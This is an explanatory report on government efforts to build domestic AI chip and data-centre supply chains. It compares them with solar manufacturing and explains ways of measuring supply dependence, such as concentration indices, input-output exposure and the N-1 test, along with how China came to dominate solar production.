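# Domestic AI chips and data centres, and what solar manufacturing shows about supply dependence

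## What are the stages in making a solar panel and an AI data centre?

Many governments now pay companies to make computer chips, assemble servers and build data centres on their own territory. They want to rely less on other countries for artificial intelligence (AI), which runs on large quantities of specialised hardware. This aim is often called "sovereign AI", but the term is used loosely. According to CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, some governments mean control over the full range of hardware and software, while others mean the ability to train models on their own data. Governments worry that a country that gets its AI through foreign companies could have its access restricted, made conditional or withdrawn when international politics shifts.

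The United States, India and Europe made a similar effort earlier with solar panels, and all have factories that turn out finished panels. PV Tech's *Onshoring solar's supply chain* reports a 2022 finding by the International Energy Agency (IEA) that most of these plants only assembled parts, which came mainly from mainland China. Such a factory still stops when the parts stop coming. Whether making the last stage of a product at home reduces reliance on foreign suppliers depends on what the earlier stages are, who can carry them out, and how long it would take to find another supplier.

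### From quartz to a solar installation

Most solar panels on the market use crystalline silicon. The IEA divides their manufacture into five segments: polysilicon, ingots, wafers, cells and modules (the industry's word for panels). Raw quartz comes before these segments, and installation comes after.

Smelters turn quartz, one of the most common minerals in the Earth's crust, into metallurgical-grade silicon, which is still far too impure for a solar cell. A chemical plant then purifies the silicon by converting it to a gaseous compound and back to a solid. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Solar Photovoltaic Manufacturing Basics* describes the Siemens process, in which the plant combines the crude silicon with hydrogen and chlorine and passes the resulting gas over a heated filament of pure silicon. The heat breaks the gas molecules apart, and silicon settles on the filament, which grows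 into a large U-shaped rod of polysilicon. The plant reuses the hydrogen and chlorine. Another method pumps gas up through a bed of small silicon beads, which gather silicon until they are too heavy to float.

Polysilicon is made up of many tiny crystals, but most solar cells work better with a single large one. The ingot maker melts the polysilicon, touches a small seed crystal to the surface and slowly pulls it upward, so that a cylinder of single-crystal silicon grows below the seed. A simpler method lets the melt solidify from the bottom up into a block of several large crystals. Diamond-coated wire saws then slice the ingot into very thin wafers, turning some of the silicon into sawdust.

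Cell fabrication turns a wafer of very pure silicon into a cell that generates electricity. The factory treats the wafer's surface with chemicals to remove saw damage and let in more light, then exposes the wafer to a gas containing a dopant, an element that changes how silicon conducts. It also adds coatings that improve performance and prints silver contacts on top to carry the current away.

In the module plant, machines connect the cells with solder-plated copper ribbons, lay them between sheets of glass and plastic, and heat the stack in an oven until it is waterproof. Workers or robots add an aluminium frame and a junction box for the cables. This last manufacturing stage, in which a factory joins parts it has bought, is called assembly. Installers then fix the modules to racks, some of which have motors to follow the sun, and wire them to an inverter, which converts the panels' direct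 current into the grid's alternating current. A typical home rooftop system has about 30 modules, according to the U.S. Department of Energy.

Thin-film panels skip most of these stages. Manufacturers deposit the light-absorbing material, most often cadmium telluride, straight onto coated glass, and a single factory usually takes the panel from glass sheet to finished product. A country that makes thin-film panels therefore does much more of the manufacturing itself than one that assembles silicon panels from imported cells.

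### From a chip design to a data centre

The central components of an AI data centre are accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs that do the calculations AI models need. Chips in general take four to six months and more than 500 steps to produce. *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that no single country can currently do all of the work for every type of chip a modern economy needs.

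Chip design comes first. Engineers decide what the chip must do, plan its architecture and lay out billions of transistors. This work requires specialised software for electronic design automation (EDA). Design firms also license ready-made blocks, such as processor cores, from other firms. Design needs few machines but accounts for about half of the value added in the chip industry, according to the OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain*. Many design firms are "fabless", meaning they own no factory, and send the finished layout to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies on contract.

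A chip factory, or fab, needs many kinds of machines before it can start production. A lithography machine projects the pattern of one layer of the chip onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive resist. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Other machines deposit thin films, etch them away, clean the wafer and inspect the result. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) stresses that these machines work together and cannot replace one another, so a fab with the best lithography but no suitable etching tools cannot make chips. A fab also needs spare parts and visiting service engineers for as long as it runs.

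Chip wafers, like solar wafers, are sliced from a silicon ingot, but chip makers need much purer silicon. The fab also uses up resists, gases, polishing slurries and many chemicals, up to 500 for some chips.

A fab builds a chip one layer at a time. For each layer, it polishes the wafer, deposits a film, applies resist, prints the pattern, etches it, implants charged atoms where the design calls for them and strips off the resist. Fabrication accounts for nearly two-thirds of the industry's spending on plant and equipment, according to the OECD.

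An accelerator also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. Memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a vertical stack of several memory chips, in their own fabs. Packaging then joins the stack and the accelerator chip.

Ordinary packaging cuts a finished wafer into individual chips, or dies, and encloses each one in a protective shell with electrical connections. Accelerators need advanced packaging, a far more demanding process that places the accelerator dies and memory stacks side by side on a shared base with extremely fine wiring between them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC calls its version CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". A single Nvidia Rubin processor joins two large chips and eight memory stacks of twelve chips each, according to a press article quoted by the newsletter writer Parekh in *AI*. That makes nearly a hundred pieces of silicon in one package.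 Marciniak points out that packaging determines how fast data moves, how much power the device draws, how well it sheds heat and how many finished packages work. A bad joint can waste several expensive dies.

From here the work is more like ordinary electronics manufacturing. Server makers mount the packaged accelerators on circuit boards, then assemble the boards into servers and racks with thousands of cheaper parts for networking, power and cooling. This assembly stage corresponds to joining solar cells into panels. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), three economists at the Bank of Italy, note in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that the number of components makes this stage much harder to trace than earlier ones, and that some of it takes place in countries near the data centres, such as Mexico.

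The data centre combines the racks with land, a building, cooling equipment and a fast internal network. AI racks need much more power in a given space than conventional servers, as Carpinelli and colleagues explain, so they need cooling and electrical equipment with much greater capacity. A shortage of cheap items such as switches or optical modules can delay a cluster even after the accelerators have arrived.

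The last stage is supplying electricity, where the difficulty is mainly delivery and has little to do with who sells it. A country may generate enough power overall while one region lacks the substations and high-voltage lines to deliver it. Akimitsu's study of the AI industry's supply chain, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treats electricity as a separate layer for this reason. In the United States, a typical new power plant waits about five years to be connected to the grid.

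### Why the hardest stage need not be the earliest

Economists call a firm upstream of another when it supplies an input to it, and downstream when it buys that input and sells closer to the final user. The terms describe only the order of supply. Polysilicon is upstream of a solar panel, and so are the machines that slice wafers, even though they do not become part of the panel. In AI hardware, the design software, the lithography machine and the memory stack are all upstream of the server.

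A chokepoint is a stage whose suppliers are so few and so slow to replace that one of them, or its government, can stop everyone who relies on it. According to Marciniak, this power depends on market share, the cost of switching, the time a new supplier needs to pass a customer's tests, the stocks that buyers hold, and the time it takes to build new capacity. A small chemical company may therefore hold this power if its product has to meet an extreme standard of purity and each customer takes many months to approve a substitute, while a large supplier with a dozen capable rivals does not.

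Price is a poor guide to which inputs matter in this way. Akimitsu sets out why with a standard result from the theory of costs. Let $C$ be the cost of making one unit of a product, $p$ the price of one input, and $\theta$ that input's share of the cost. Then

$$\frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p} = \theta,$$

which means that a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the cost of the product by $\theta$ per cent. Suppose a chemical makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip. If its price doubles, the chip costs about 0.1 per cent more and hardly anyone notices. If the chemical cannot be had at all, there is no chip. For small inputs the danger lies almost entirely in losing the supply, and a country could watch its import bills closely without seeing it.

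A stage that lies further upstream is not necessarily harder to replace. Quartz is at the very start of the solar chain, but it is common all over the world. Packaging is the last stage of chip manufacturing, according to Domino Theory's *Advanced Packaging Is the Latest AI Bottleneck*, and by the OECD's figures assembly, testing and packaging together make up only about 5 per cent of the chip industry's value added. (That is an average over all chips, most of them much simpler than an accelerator.) Yet in July 2026 the accelerator dies that TSMC was making for Nvidia in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, reported this of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, reported it of the newer GB300.

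The flights suggest that even Nvidia had no other packager ready to take dies that were already in the United States. Other companies, including Amkor and Samsung, also offer packaging, so the flights do not prove that the work can only be done in Taiwan. According to Domino Theory, technical complexity and cultural differences have made it hard to copy abroad the close ties between firms in Taiwan's packaging industry.

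Advanced packaging and server assembly are both late stages in making AI hardware, so "the last stage" is ambiguous. A country that assembles servers still buys the packaged accelerators. Learning advanced packaging would reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers for one of the hardest stages to replace.

### What governments do about it

A tariff is a tax on imports, paid by the importer. It makes foreign products more expensive so that domestic factories with higher costs can compete, and domestic buyers bear much of the expense. Its effect depends on which stage of production it covers. India's 2022 customs duty was 40 per cent on modules (finished panels) and 25 per cent on cells. The duty on an imported panel worth 100 dollars was therefore 40 dollars, while the duty on a set of imported cells worth, say, 50 dollars was 12.50. A company could save a good deal by importing the cells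 and assembling the panel in India. Vinay Rustagi of the consultancy Bridge to India told PV Tech that the duty was quite a bit higher than the estimated extra cost of making modules in India.

An anti-dumping duty is narrower, applying only to a particular product from particular countries, often at a different rate for each exporting firm. Officials impose it after finding that the exporters sold below a fair price and that this harmed domestic producers. If a manufacturer charges 100 dollars for a panel at home and 80 dollars abroad, the duty would be the 20-dollar gap, or 25 per cent of the export price. A countervailing duty works in much the same way against foreign subsidies. Because both apply to goods from named countries, a company may try to avoid them by moving the final manufacturing steps to a third country. The US Commerce Department has investigated whether companies did this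 with solar imports from Southeast Asia. Investigators have to decide how much work in the third country is enough to make the panel a product of that country.

With a production subsidy, the government pays the manufacturer instead of taxing its rivals. The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered solar manufacturers a choice between a tax credit for each unit they made and a credit worth 30 per cent of their factory investment. The per-unit credit rewards only a plant that runs, while the investment credit helps most with the cost of building one. As with tariffs, the effect depends heavily on which products are eligible. The American list ranged from polysilicon and wafers to modules and inverters. India offered grants for high-efficiency cells and tied them to the use of local components, so that a firm could not collect the money for assembly alone.

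Under an export control, the supplying country's government forbids the sale of certain goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers, or requires a licence for each sale. In AI hardware, it can restrict almost any stage, including finished accelerators, the machines that make them, design software, special materials and even access to computing power through the cloud. Unlike a tariff, which raises a product's price, an export control can leave the buyer without the product, but only if there are few other suppliers to turn to. Marciniak observes that restrictions hurt most at first, when nobody can approve an alternative quickly, and that over a longer period they push buyers to stockpile, find substitutes and fund a parallel industry of their own.

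## How can a country's dependence on a supplier be measured?

A country's dependence on a foreign supplier is how much it would lose, and for how long, if that supplier stopped supplying it. Nobody can observe this loss in advance, so officials often use the direct import share instead, which is the fraction of a country's purchases of a product that comes straight from the supplier. This share is easy to calculate from customs records, but it can overstate or understate dependence.

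A supplier's share of a buyer's inputs overstates dependence when the buyer could switch quickly. *Hidden Exposure*, by Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023), gives the example of American textile firms, which buy many of their inputs from China but could often find another seller, because the products are simple and plenty of other countries export them. The paper contrasts textiles with truck transmissions, where switching is much harder.

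The import share understates dependence when a country has taken over only the last stage of production. The IEA projects that, if governments carry out their stated policies, net imports of battery cells from China would fall from around half of EU demand in 2025 to around a quarter by 2035. But over the same period, Europe's reliance on Chinese cathodes, the positive electrodes inside the cells, would rise from about 15 per cent to 45 per cent, and its reliance on Chinese anodes, the negative electrodes, would stay near 75 per cent.

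### How concentrated the suppliers are

A better measure has to take account of the alternatives. Economists usually begin with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which Akimitsu uses to compare the inputs to AI. If $s_i$ is supplier $i$'s percentage share of the market, then

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2 .$$

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a single supplier scores 10,000 and four equal suppliers score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers with the same score. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, equivalent to between five and six equal firms.

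The index can differ greatly depending on whether the suppliers are companies or countries, as solar wafers show. The largest wafer maker, China's LONGi, has 17 per cent of world capacity, according to the IEA's *Energy Technology Perspectives 2026* (2026). Since no company has a larger share, the index across companies cannot be higher than about 1,700, which would not greatly concern a competition lawyer. But about 95 per cent of wafer capacity is in China, which by itself puts the index across countries above 9,000. The company figure is the right one for assessing the risk of a bankruptcy or a strike, while the country figure is the right one for an export ban, which would bind every wafer maker in China at once.

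Neither index measures whether a buyer could do without the product. Akimitsu notes that a concentration figure is informative only if the market's boundary is drawn where substitution becomes hard. One way to examine substitution directly is to check each product. Karbevska, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this for electric vehicles in *Structural Consequences of Policy-Based Interventions on the Global Supply Chain Network*, using supply links among 18,833 companies. They simulated a rule requiring North American firms to find an additional supplier outside China for everything they bought there, and found 13 products that nobody outside China made. When they required the firms to buy only within North America, the number of products without a supplier rose to 503. Most of what these firms bought from China therefore had another maker somewhere, but the count doesn't show how much that maker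 could ship.

### Counting the inputs inside other inputs

A country's dependence is hard to measure because its suppliers have suppliers of their own. General Motors had 856 direct suppliers and an estimated 18,000 indirect ones, according to a study cited by Baldwin and colleagues. If an American carmaker buys a part from Canada, trade statistics record it as Canadian, even if the Canadian firm built it from Chinese components. Baldwin and colleagues call the recorded figure "face value" exposure. "Look-through" exposure counts reliance on a country through all the inputs used to make other inputs.

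They calculate it with input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1950s. The starting point is a table showing how much each industry in each country buys from every other industry. Let $A$ be the matrix of these purchases per dollar of output, and $y$ the final goods that customers want. Making $y$ takes inputs worth $Ay$. Making those inputs takes further inputs worth $A^2y$, and so on without end. Total production $x$ is therefore

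$$x = y + Ay + A^2y + \dots = (I-A)^{-1}y ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The last expression adds up the infinite series in one step. Suppose a carmaker spends 100 dollars on parts, 5 of them in China and 95 in North America, and the North American firms spend a tenth of their revenue on Chinese components. Face-value exposure to China is 5 dollars. One round further back it is already 14.50.

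Baldwin and colleagues applied the method to 17 American manufacturing industries, using OECD data for 2018. On a look-through basis, China supplied 5.1 per cent of the US vehicle industry's manufactured inputs, about four times the face-value figure. China was the top foreign supplier to just over 60 per cent of the 17 industries at face value, but to all of them except pharmaceuticals on a look-through basis. Chinese manufacturers got 0.6 per cent of their inputs from the United States, while American manufacturers got 3.5 per cent of theirs from China.

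These percentages are still small, and the United States bought more than 80 per cent of its industrial inputs at home. Baldwin and colleagues conclude that policy should focus on individual products rather than on manufacturing as a whole. Input-output tables cannot measure dependence on individual products, because they group products into industries. They also don't show how easily a buyer could switch suppliers, and they are published years late. Customs data are far more detailed. In 2018, a single country supplied at least 80 per cent of the import value for about a quarter of the 18,043 products that the United States imported. But customs data cover only direct imports and don't trace the inputs from other countries that went into them.

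Input-output tables can also be used to simulate a cut-off. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (2026) models a complete stop in the inputs that one foreign country sells to Indian industry, calculates the effect on the Indian economy, and repeats this for each supplying country. This comes much closer to measuring dependence as the loss a country would suffer if supply stopped. But the method works with whole industries and money values, so it can understate the damage from losing a cheap part that a production line can't run without.

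### The N-1 test

Electrical engineers check a power grid by asking whether it could keep running after losing its largest component. With $N$ components in place, they test the system with $N-1$. The same test works for a supply chain if one removes the largest supplier and calculates how much demand the others could still meet. For supplier $s$,

$$R_s = \min_i \frac{C_i^{(-s)}}{D_i} ,$$

where $C_i^{(-s)}$ is what everyone except $s$ could produce at stage $i$, and $D_i$ is what that stage must deliver to satisfy final demand. Both have to be in the same unit, such as gigawatts (GW) of finished panels. A result of 1 or more means that the others could cover everything. The formula takes the minimum because a panel needs every stage, so spare capacity in module assembly is no help to a factory without wafers.

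The IEA published its first N-1 analysis of this kind in 2026, for solar power, wind turbines, batteries and heat pumps. It used data for 2024 and removed the largest exporter, which was China at nearly every manufacturing stage. It assumed that all other factories ran at 85 per cent of their rated capacity, and compared their output with demand outside China. For solar panels, those factories could have met most of the demand for modules, just over half for cells, less than half for polysilicon and solar glass, and about a quarter for wafers. $R_s$ for solar is therefore about 0.25.

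The other technologies follow the same pattern. Factories outside China could in principle assemble enough finished products, but every supply chain had at least one step where they could cover only about a quarter of demand or less. For heat pumps this step was making rotary compressors, and for wind turbines it was refining rare earths, where less than a tenth of world capacity was outside China. However, the minimum rule holds only for products that need the scarce input, and the magnets made from these metals go almost exclusively into offshore turbines, which were only 8 per cent of new wind capacity in 2024.

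The IEA treats its results as an upper bound on what the rest of the world could produce. Many plants outside China run well below capacity, and raising them to 85 per cent would take time and money. Some also sell to China and would need new customers. About 12 per cent of Europe's polysilicon output, for example, goes there to be made into wafers. Chinese firms also control around 85 per cent of the wafer capacity outside China. If those plants stopped as well, the 25 per cent coverage would fall to about 4 per cent. That is an extreme assumption, as host governments might well keep the factories running, but China already claims that its controls on some battery and magnet supply chains apply beyond its borders.

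The test can also be applied to the loss of a single factory instead of a country. The largest wafer plant, in Inner Mongolia, could supply 9 per cent of the world market, as much as the European Union and India together install. Yet the IEA expects that other producers could replace its output fairly easily, because wafer makers had capacity for more than one and a half times world demand. Much of that spare capacity is in China, so it would not help against a Chinese export ban.

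The IEA estimates that if China stopped exporting solar components, module factories elsewhere would lose about $1 billion of output a month. If it stopped exports from its battery supply chain, electric-car factories abroad would lose about $17 billion a month, more than half of it in the European Union. The agency expects no major change in this dependence before 2030. If China stopped exporting the chemicals used to make cathodes in 2030, up to two-thirds of battery cell production outside China could stop. Buyers would then have to import more finished cells, most obviously from China.

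### American solar panels as a worked example

*Mapping the gaps in the US solar supply chain*, a 2026 PV Tech article by Ramadan, reports that the United States now assembles enough modules to meet its own demand. Measured by import share, the country would look close to independent. Ramadan's figures also allow a much stricter version of the N-1 test, one that removes all foreign suppliers at once.

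American factories produced 51.5 GW of modules. Of these, 37.5 GW used crystalline silicon and the other 14 GW were thin-film panels, which need no wafers. The silicon panels needed the following inputs:

| Stage | US capacity (GW) | US output (GW) | Output as share of silicon panels made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon modules | 61 | 37.5 | 100% |
| Silicon cells | 10 | 5.2 | 14% |
| Wafers | 5 | 3.2 | 9% |
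| Polysilicon for solar | 36 (some of it for chips) | 15.5 | 41% |

The domestic share is lowest at the wafer stage. Since $3.2 / 37.5 \approx 0.085$, at most about 9 per cent of the silicon panels could have contained American wafers. Adding the thin-film panels gives $(14 + 3.2)/51.5 \approx 0.33$, so about a third of all panels could have avoided imported wafers. The wafer share is low because investors have put most of their money into cells and modules. The share for polysilicon is much higher, at 41 per cent, but American ingots often have to be sliced into wafers abroad, so a panel can start and finish in the United States and still depend on a foreign factory.

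The 9 per cent is an upper limit on domestic content, not the share of production that would survive if only China stopped exporting. In that case, wafers and cells from other countries, which the calculation leaves out, would matter a great deal. It also leaves out stocks in American warehouses and the wafer plants' unused capacity, which at full use would raise the limit to about 13 per cent. But the calculation also understates dependence in some ways, because it assumes that every American wafer ends up in an American panel and ignores the glass, silver and aluminium that panels need, who owns the factories and where their machines come from.

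### Replacement time and stocks

The N-1 test gives the depth of a shortage but not its length. That depends on replacement time, meaning how long it takes to build and qualify another source, and on how much the buyers have in stock. Let $T$ be the replacement time in months, $S$ the stock in months of normal use, and $R$ the share of demand that other suppliers can meet at once (with $R$ below 1). If the new source arrives all at once after $T$ months, the lost output, in months of normal production, is roughly

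$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; (1-R)\,T - S\bigr).$$

Suppose a country's main supplier stops shipping, other suppliers can cover a quarter of its needs, a new factory takes two years to build, and buyers hold three months' stock. The country loses $0.75 \times 24 - 3 = 15$ months of output. Doubling the stock reduces the loss to 12 months, while halving the time to build the factory reduces it to 6. Stocks are most useful against short interruptions, or for inputs so small and cheap that a firm can store years of supply.

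Replacement time is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, because a nominal substitute may not work in practice. *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness* (2026) points out that qualification, the testing a buyer requires before it accepts a new supplier's part, determines whether the substitute is usable in time. Even when another AI chip is available, Marciniak notes, a buyer may have to rewrite its programs and retrain its engineers.

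Know-how also matters, and a domestic factory does not always bring it. The Chinese battery maker CATL announced a €7.3 billion plant in Hungary in 2022. Bartha (2026), in *Hosting is not capturing*, examined the accounts of Hungary's largest companies from 2010 to 2024 and found that battery production there had stayed in the lowest-value stage. State support required investment, revenue and job retention, but the decree governing it listed technical capability only as a factor to consider. Such plants reduce cell imports, but they are unlikely to make Hungary much quicker at replacing its foreign partners.

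### A cut in parts and a cut in machines

How soon a cutoff does damage also depends on what the supplier withholds. A module factory that loses its supply of cells stops when its stock runs out. If it loses access to new machines, it can keep using the ones it has. At first it only loses the ability to expand, but its output later falls as parts wear out and aren't replaced. If a tenth of the remaining machines drop out each year, 73 per cent of the factory's capacity is left after three years. The decline could be much faster if every machine needs a spare part that only the supplier makes.

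The IEA points out that where China makes nearly all of a product, most of the companies that build the factory equipment are Chinese too, since their customers are there. A country that moves into the earlier stages of solar manufacturing, for example by building a wafer plant, may therefore raise its N-1 score while relying on Chinese machines. Losing access to those machines would affect production over years, rather than stopping it within weeks as a loss of parts could. That is an improvement, but the N-1 formula for parts would count it as complete independence.

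Equipment already installed can also keep working after supplies are cut off. A shortage of new solar panels does not reduce the output of existing panels, whereas a gas power station stops generating without gas. The IEA therefore considers disruptions in clean-energy supply chains less immediately harmful than disruptions in fossil fuels. However, a supplier with remote access might still be able to interfere with installed equipment. About 200 GW of solar capacity in Europe is connected to Chinese-made inverters, some of which could in principle receive commands from outside. In 2024 Lithuania blocked Chinese suppliers' remote access to the control systems of solar, wind and storage plants.

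### When concentration becomes leverage

A supplier may dominate a market for decades without its government using that dominance. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) set out the conditions under which a government can use it, and called the result "weaponized interdependence". They describe the world economy as a set of networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. Companies build these hubs for commercial reasons. New users join the network that already has the most users, and firms find it cheaper to route everything through one intermediary.

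A government with authority over a hub can use it in two ways. The "chokepoint effect" is the power to cut others off from the hub. The "panopticon effect" is the power to gather information from what passes through it, and is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everybody else. For both, the hub must have a central position, and the government also needs legal jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions that allow the government to give the necessary orders.

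Farrell and Newman test this on two networks. In financial messaging, which banks use to arrange payments to each other, the United States and its allies could, if they agreed, demand information and exclude a country. On the internet, the United States could collect information without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that other countries be cut off. The United States was central to both networks, so the difference came from law and institutions.

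Their cases are communication networks, and they expect the theory to fit poorly where many suppliers sell a commodity without any shared infrastructure. Solar wafers fall in between, because there are many producers and none is a hub, but nearly all are under one government. Rare-earth magnets suggest that one government's authority over producers can be enough to disrupt buyers abroad. When China restricted magnet exports in early 2025, several foreign makers of electric motors and other machinery had to halt production, according to the IEA.

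A government's leverage is limited because a sanction also hurts its own companies, which lose customers. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) counts the losses on both sides of a broken trade link, so a government's power comes from the difference between them. The target may also have a chokepoint of its own. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) shows that two countries can hold substantial power over each other at the same time through different supply chains. A country that depends on Chinese magnets is in a stronger position if China depends on it for lithography machines.

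The most disputed limit is time. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, the theorists of interdependence whom Farrell and Newman criticise, expected lopsided networks to become more even as others filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply that such networks reinforce themselves and resist change in the short to medium term, though they accept that the networks may change in the longer term. The disagreement is partly about how long replacement takes, which varies by input and depends on what the hub's owner does in the meantime. Bartha argues that governments holding a chokepoint resist their customers' attempts to diversify, because a second source would end their leverage.

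## How did China come to dominate solar manufacturing?

When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it made less than 1 per cent of the world's solar panels. By 2007 it was the largest producer. Its companies imported machines and polysilicon, made panels and exported nearly all of them, so a cut in imports would have stopped them quickly. AltEnergyMag (2007) put China's polysilicon output in 2006 at about 230 tonnes and demand from its chip and solar makers at 4,380 tonnes, which meant that imports met about 95 per cent of demand. By 2021 China made most of the world's supply at every stage, from polysilicon to finished panels. Its solar industry is the best evidence that backward integration, starting with assembly and then moving into the earlier stages, can work.

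### From imported machines to polysilicon

China had a few small solar-cell factories in the 1980s, but they could still make only 4.5 megawatts (MW) a year in 2002, when Suntech opened a 10 MW production line in the city of Wuxi. Yingli completed a 3 MW line the next year. Many of the founders were scientists who had trained abroad, above all at the University of New South Wales in Australia. Wuxi's government put 6 million dollars into Suntech for three-quarters of the shares, according to Nahm (2023), in *Trailing—or Governing—the Market?*

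New firms could easily buy the technology. The main patents had expired, and one leading Chinese manufacturer imported 80 per cent of its cell-making equipment, mostly from Germany and the United States (Gallagher and Zhang, 2013, *Innovation and Technology Transfer Across Global Value Chains*). Suppliers such as Germany's Centrotherm sold complete production lines, with much of the know-how built into the machines.

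The customers were abroad too. Germany and Spain paid solar panel owners generously for their electricity, and Germany's improved terms in 2004 drew more Chinese firms into the business. Trina Solar earned 81 per cent of its revenue in those two countries in 2007. That year Chinese factories made 1,340 MW of panels, while China installed 20 MW.

Trina's early history shows how quickly a company could expand into the earlier stages of production. It began in 1997 as an installer, opened its first module plant in early 2005, started making crystalline silicon later that year and added wafers in 2006. By 2009 it could make 500 MW of ingots and wafers and 600 MW of cells and modules a year. Chinese companies that had not started as assemblers also entered the earlier stages. JA Solar began making wafers in Shanghai in 2005, and an entrepreneur who had made a fortune from protective gloves and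 saw a market in wafers founded LDK in 2006.

Profit was one reason for solar companies to move into earlier stages of production. Gallagher and Zhang cite figures for 2006 in which Chinese module makers kept 9 per cent of their selling price as profit, cell makers 22 per cent, wafer makers 26 per cent and polysilicon makers 50 per cent. A company that did all four would have kept 46 per cent of the price of the finished panel.

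The other reason was a shortage of polysilicon, as demand outran supply from 2004 to early 2008 and the price peaked at around 500 dollars a kilogram. Polysilicon production was a much harder stage to enter, because Japanese and German producers refused to transfer their technology. Chinese firms acquired some technology from Russia and developed the rest themselves. China's share of world output rose from 0.5 per cent in 2005 to 32 per cent in 2010, enough for about three-quarters of its own demand, although its polysilicon was still dirtier and more expensive to make than imports. However, Knowledge at Wharton reports that the panel maker Trina dropped a plan for a 10,000-tonne polysilicon plant that would have cost nearly a billion dollars. By the end of 2009, the price of polysilicon had fallen to 50 to 55 dollars a kilogram.

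Purifying silicon takes a lot of electricity, and the OECD's *Government support in the solar and wind value chains* (2024) credits cheap coal power in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia with helping module makers start producing polysilicon. Between 2010 and 2015, China's polysilicon capacity grew twice as fast as the rest of the world's. Prices fell by more than 70 per cent, and American, German and Japanese producers lost market share. In 2014 China imposed anti-dumping duties on polysilicon from the United States, which had put duties on Chinese panels two years earlier. China was already making a third of the world's polysilicon by 2010, so its duties cannot explain how it entered the industry, but they helped its producers compete at home against established American ones.

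The table shows China's share of world production at each stage, except for the 2021 wafer figure, which is a share of capacity. The 2010 polysilicon figure comes from Gallagher and Zhang. The other 2010 figures and all the 2021 figures come from the OECD. The 2024 figures come from the China Photovoltaic Industry Association, as quoted by Power Peak Digest.

| Stage | 2010 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
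| Polysilicon | 32% | 80% | 93% |
| Wafers | 80% | 97% | 97% |
| Cells | 60% | 80% | 92% |
| Modules | 50% | 70% | 86% |

By 2021 module assembly had become the stage with the smallest Chinese share, partly because Chinese companies had moved some assembly to Southeast Asia to avoid American duties, while still buying their wafers in China. Chinese firms' share of the solar market, including their overseas plants, rose from 14 per cent in 2005 to 87 per cent in 2024, according to the Financial Times' *Chinese firms’ market share gains driven by subsidies, says OECD*.

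### What governments paid

Nahm argues that the central government mostly reacted to what cities and provinces had started. Local officials won promotion partly on growth and employment, so they had reason to help solar companies expand. Beijing offered no nationwide subsidy for installing panels until 2009, after the financial crisis had cut European demand. In 2010 it named solar a "strategic emerging industry", a signal to local governments and state-owned banks to keep supporting it. State-owned banks reportedly offered wind and solar firms $47 billion in credit lines between 2010 and 2012, but the firms had drawn only a fraction of this by the end of 2011.

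Analysts disagree about how cheap this credit was. Nahm found interest rates of 2.5 to 8.5 per cent and little public evidence that they were far below the market, but the OECD counts below-market borrowing among the larger forms of support. Both can be right, because an ordinary interest rate is cheap for a company that an ordinary bank would turn away. Trina broke the conditions of its loans in 2011 and 2012, and state-owned banks waived them both times.

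The OECD used company accounts to measure subsidies to the largest manufacturers in 15 industries, counting grants, income tax reductions and below-market loans. It found that solar was the most heavily subsidised from 2005 to 2024, at nearly 3.2 per cent of revenue against an average of 0.9 per cent. The subsidies peaked around the 2008–09 financial crisis, and again in 2015, 2018 and 2023. Tax reductions and cheap loans generally contributed more than grants. Many Chinese firms paid 15 per cent income tax instead of 25. Grants to Chinese firms rose sharply after 2020 and stayed high in 2024, while the other two types declined.

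China accounted for 17.4 billion dollars of solar manufacturing subsidies between 2010 and 2024, and OECD countries for 3.9 billion, according to pv magazine's *How massive subsidies helped drive a 90% collapse in solar costs* (2026). More than half of the OECD total came in the last two years, mostly through American tax credits. The Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT (2026), reports that solar manufacturers in OECD countries received larger subsidies than Chinese ones in 2023 and 2024. This can only be true relative to sales, since China still accounted for 62 per cent of total subsidies in 2024.

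These totals leave out cheap land, cheap electricity and government shareholdings on generous terms, which the OECD could not measure, so Wuxi's stake in Suntech would not count. The true Chinese figure is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

### Subsidies, scale and learning

The average module price fell by 95 per cent, from about 3.90 dollars per watt in 2005 to 0.20 in 2023. A subsidy worth 3 per cent of revenue cannot have caused this just by covering part of the cost. If subsidies mattered a great deal, they must have changed how much firms built and what they learned by building it.

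*Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of local solar subsidies by comparing Chinese cities. The researchers read the texts of local solar regulations and found 78 subsidy policies in 43 of 358 cities. For each city that adopted a subsidy, they built a comparison from cities that never did but had followed a similar trend beforehand, and measured the gap that opened afterwards. Patenting rose by 64 per cent on average, and output, exports and the number of firms also rose and stayed higher. Subsidies for production and innovation did more for local industry than subsidies for installing panels.

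A city may gain only because factories move there from elsewhere. To check for this, the team built a model of the national economy in which cities take business from each other but also learn from each other's innovations. In the model, subsidies explain 38 per cent of the growth in revenue and about half of the fall in prices. Each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens about 1.65 dollars of benefit, not counting environmental gains. Innovation subsidies gave the best value, but this conclusion depends heavily on the model because no city offered innovation subsidies without production subsidies.

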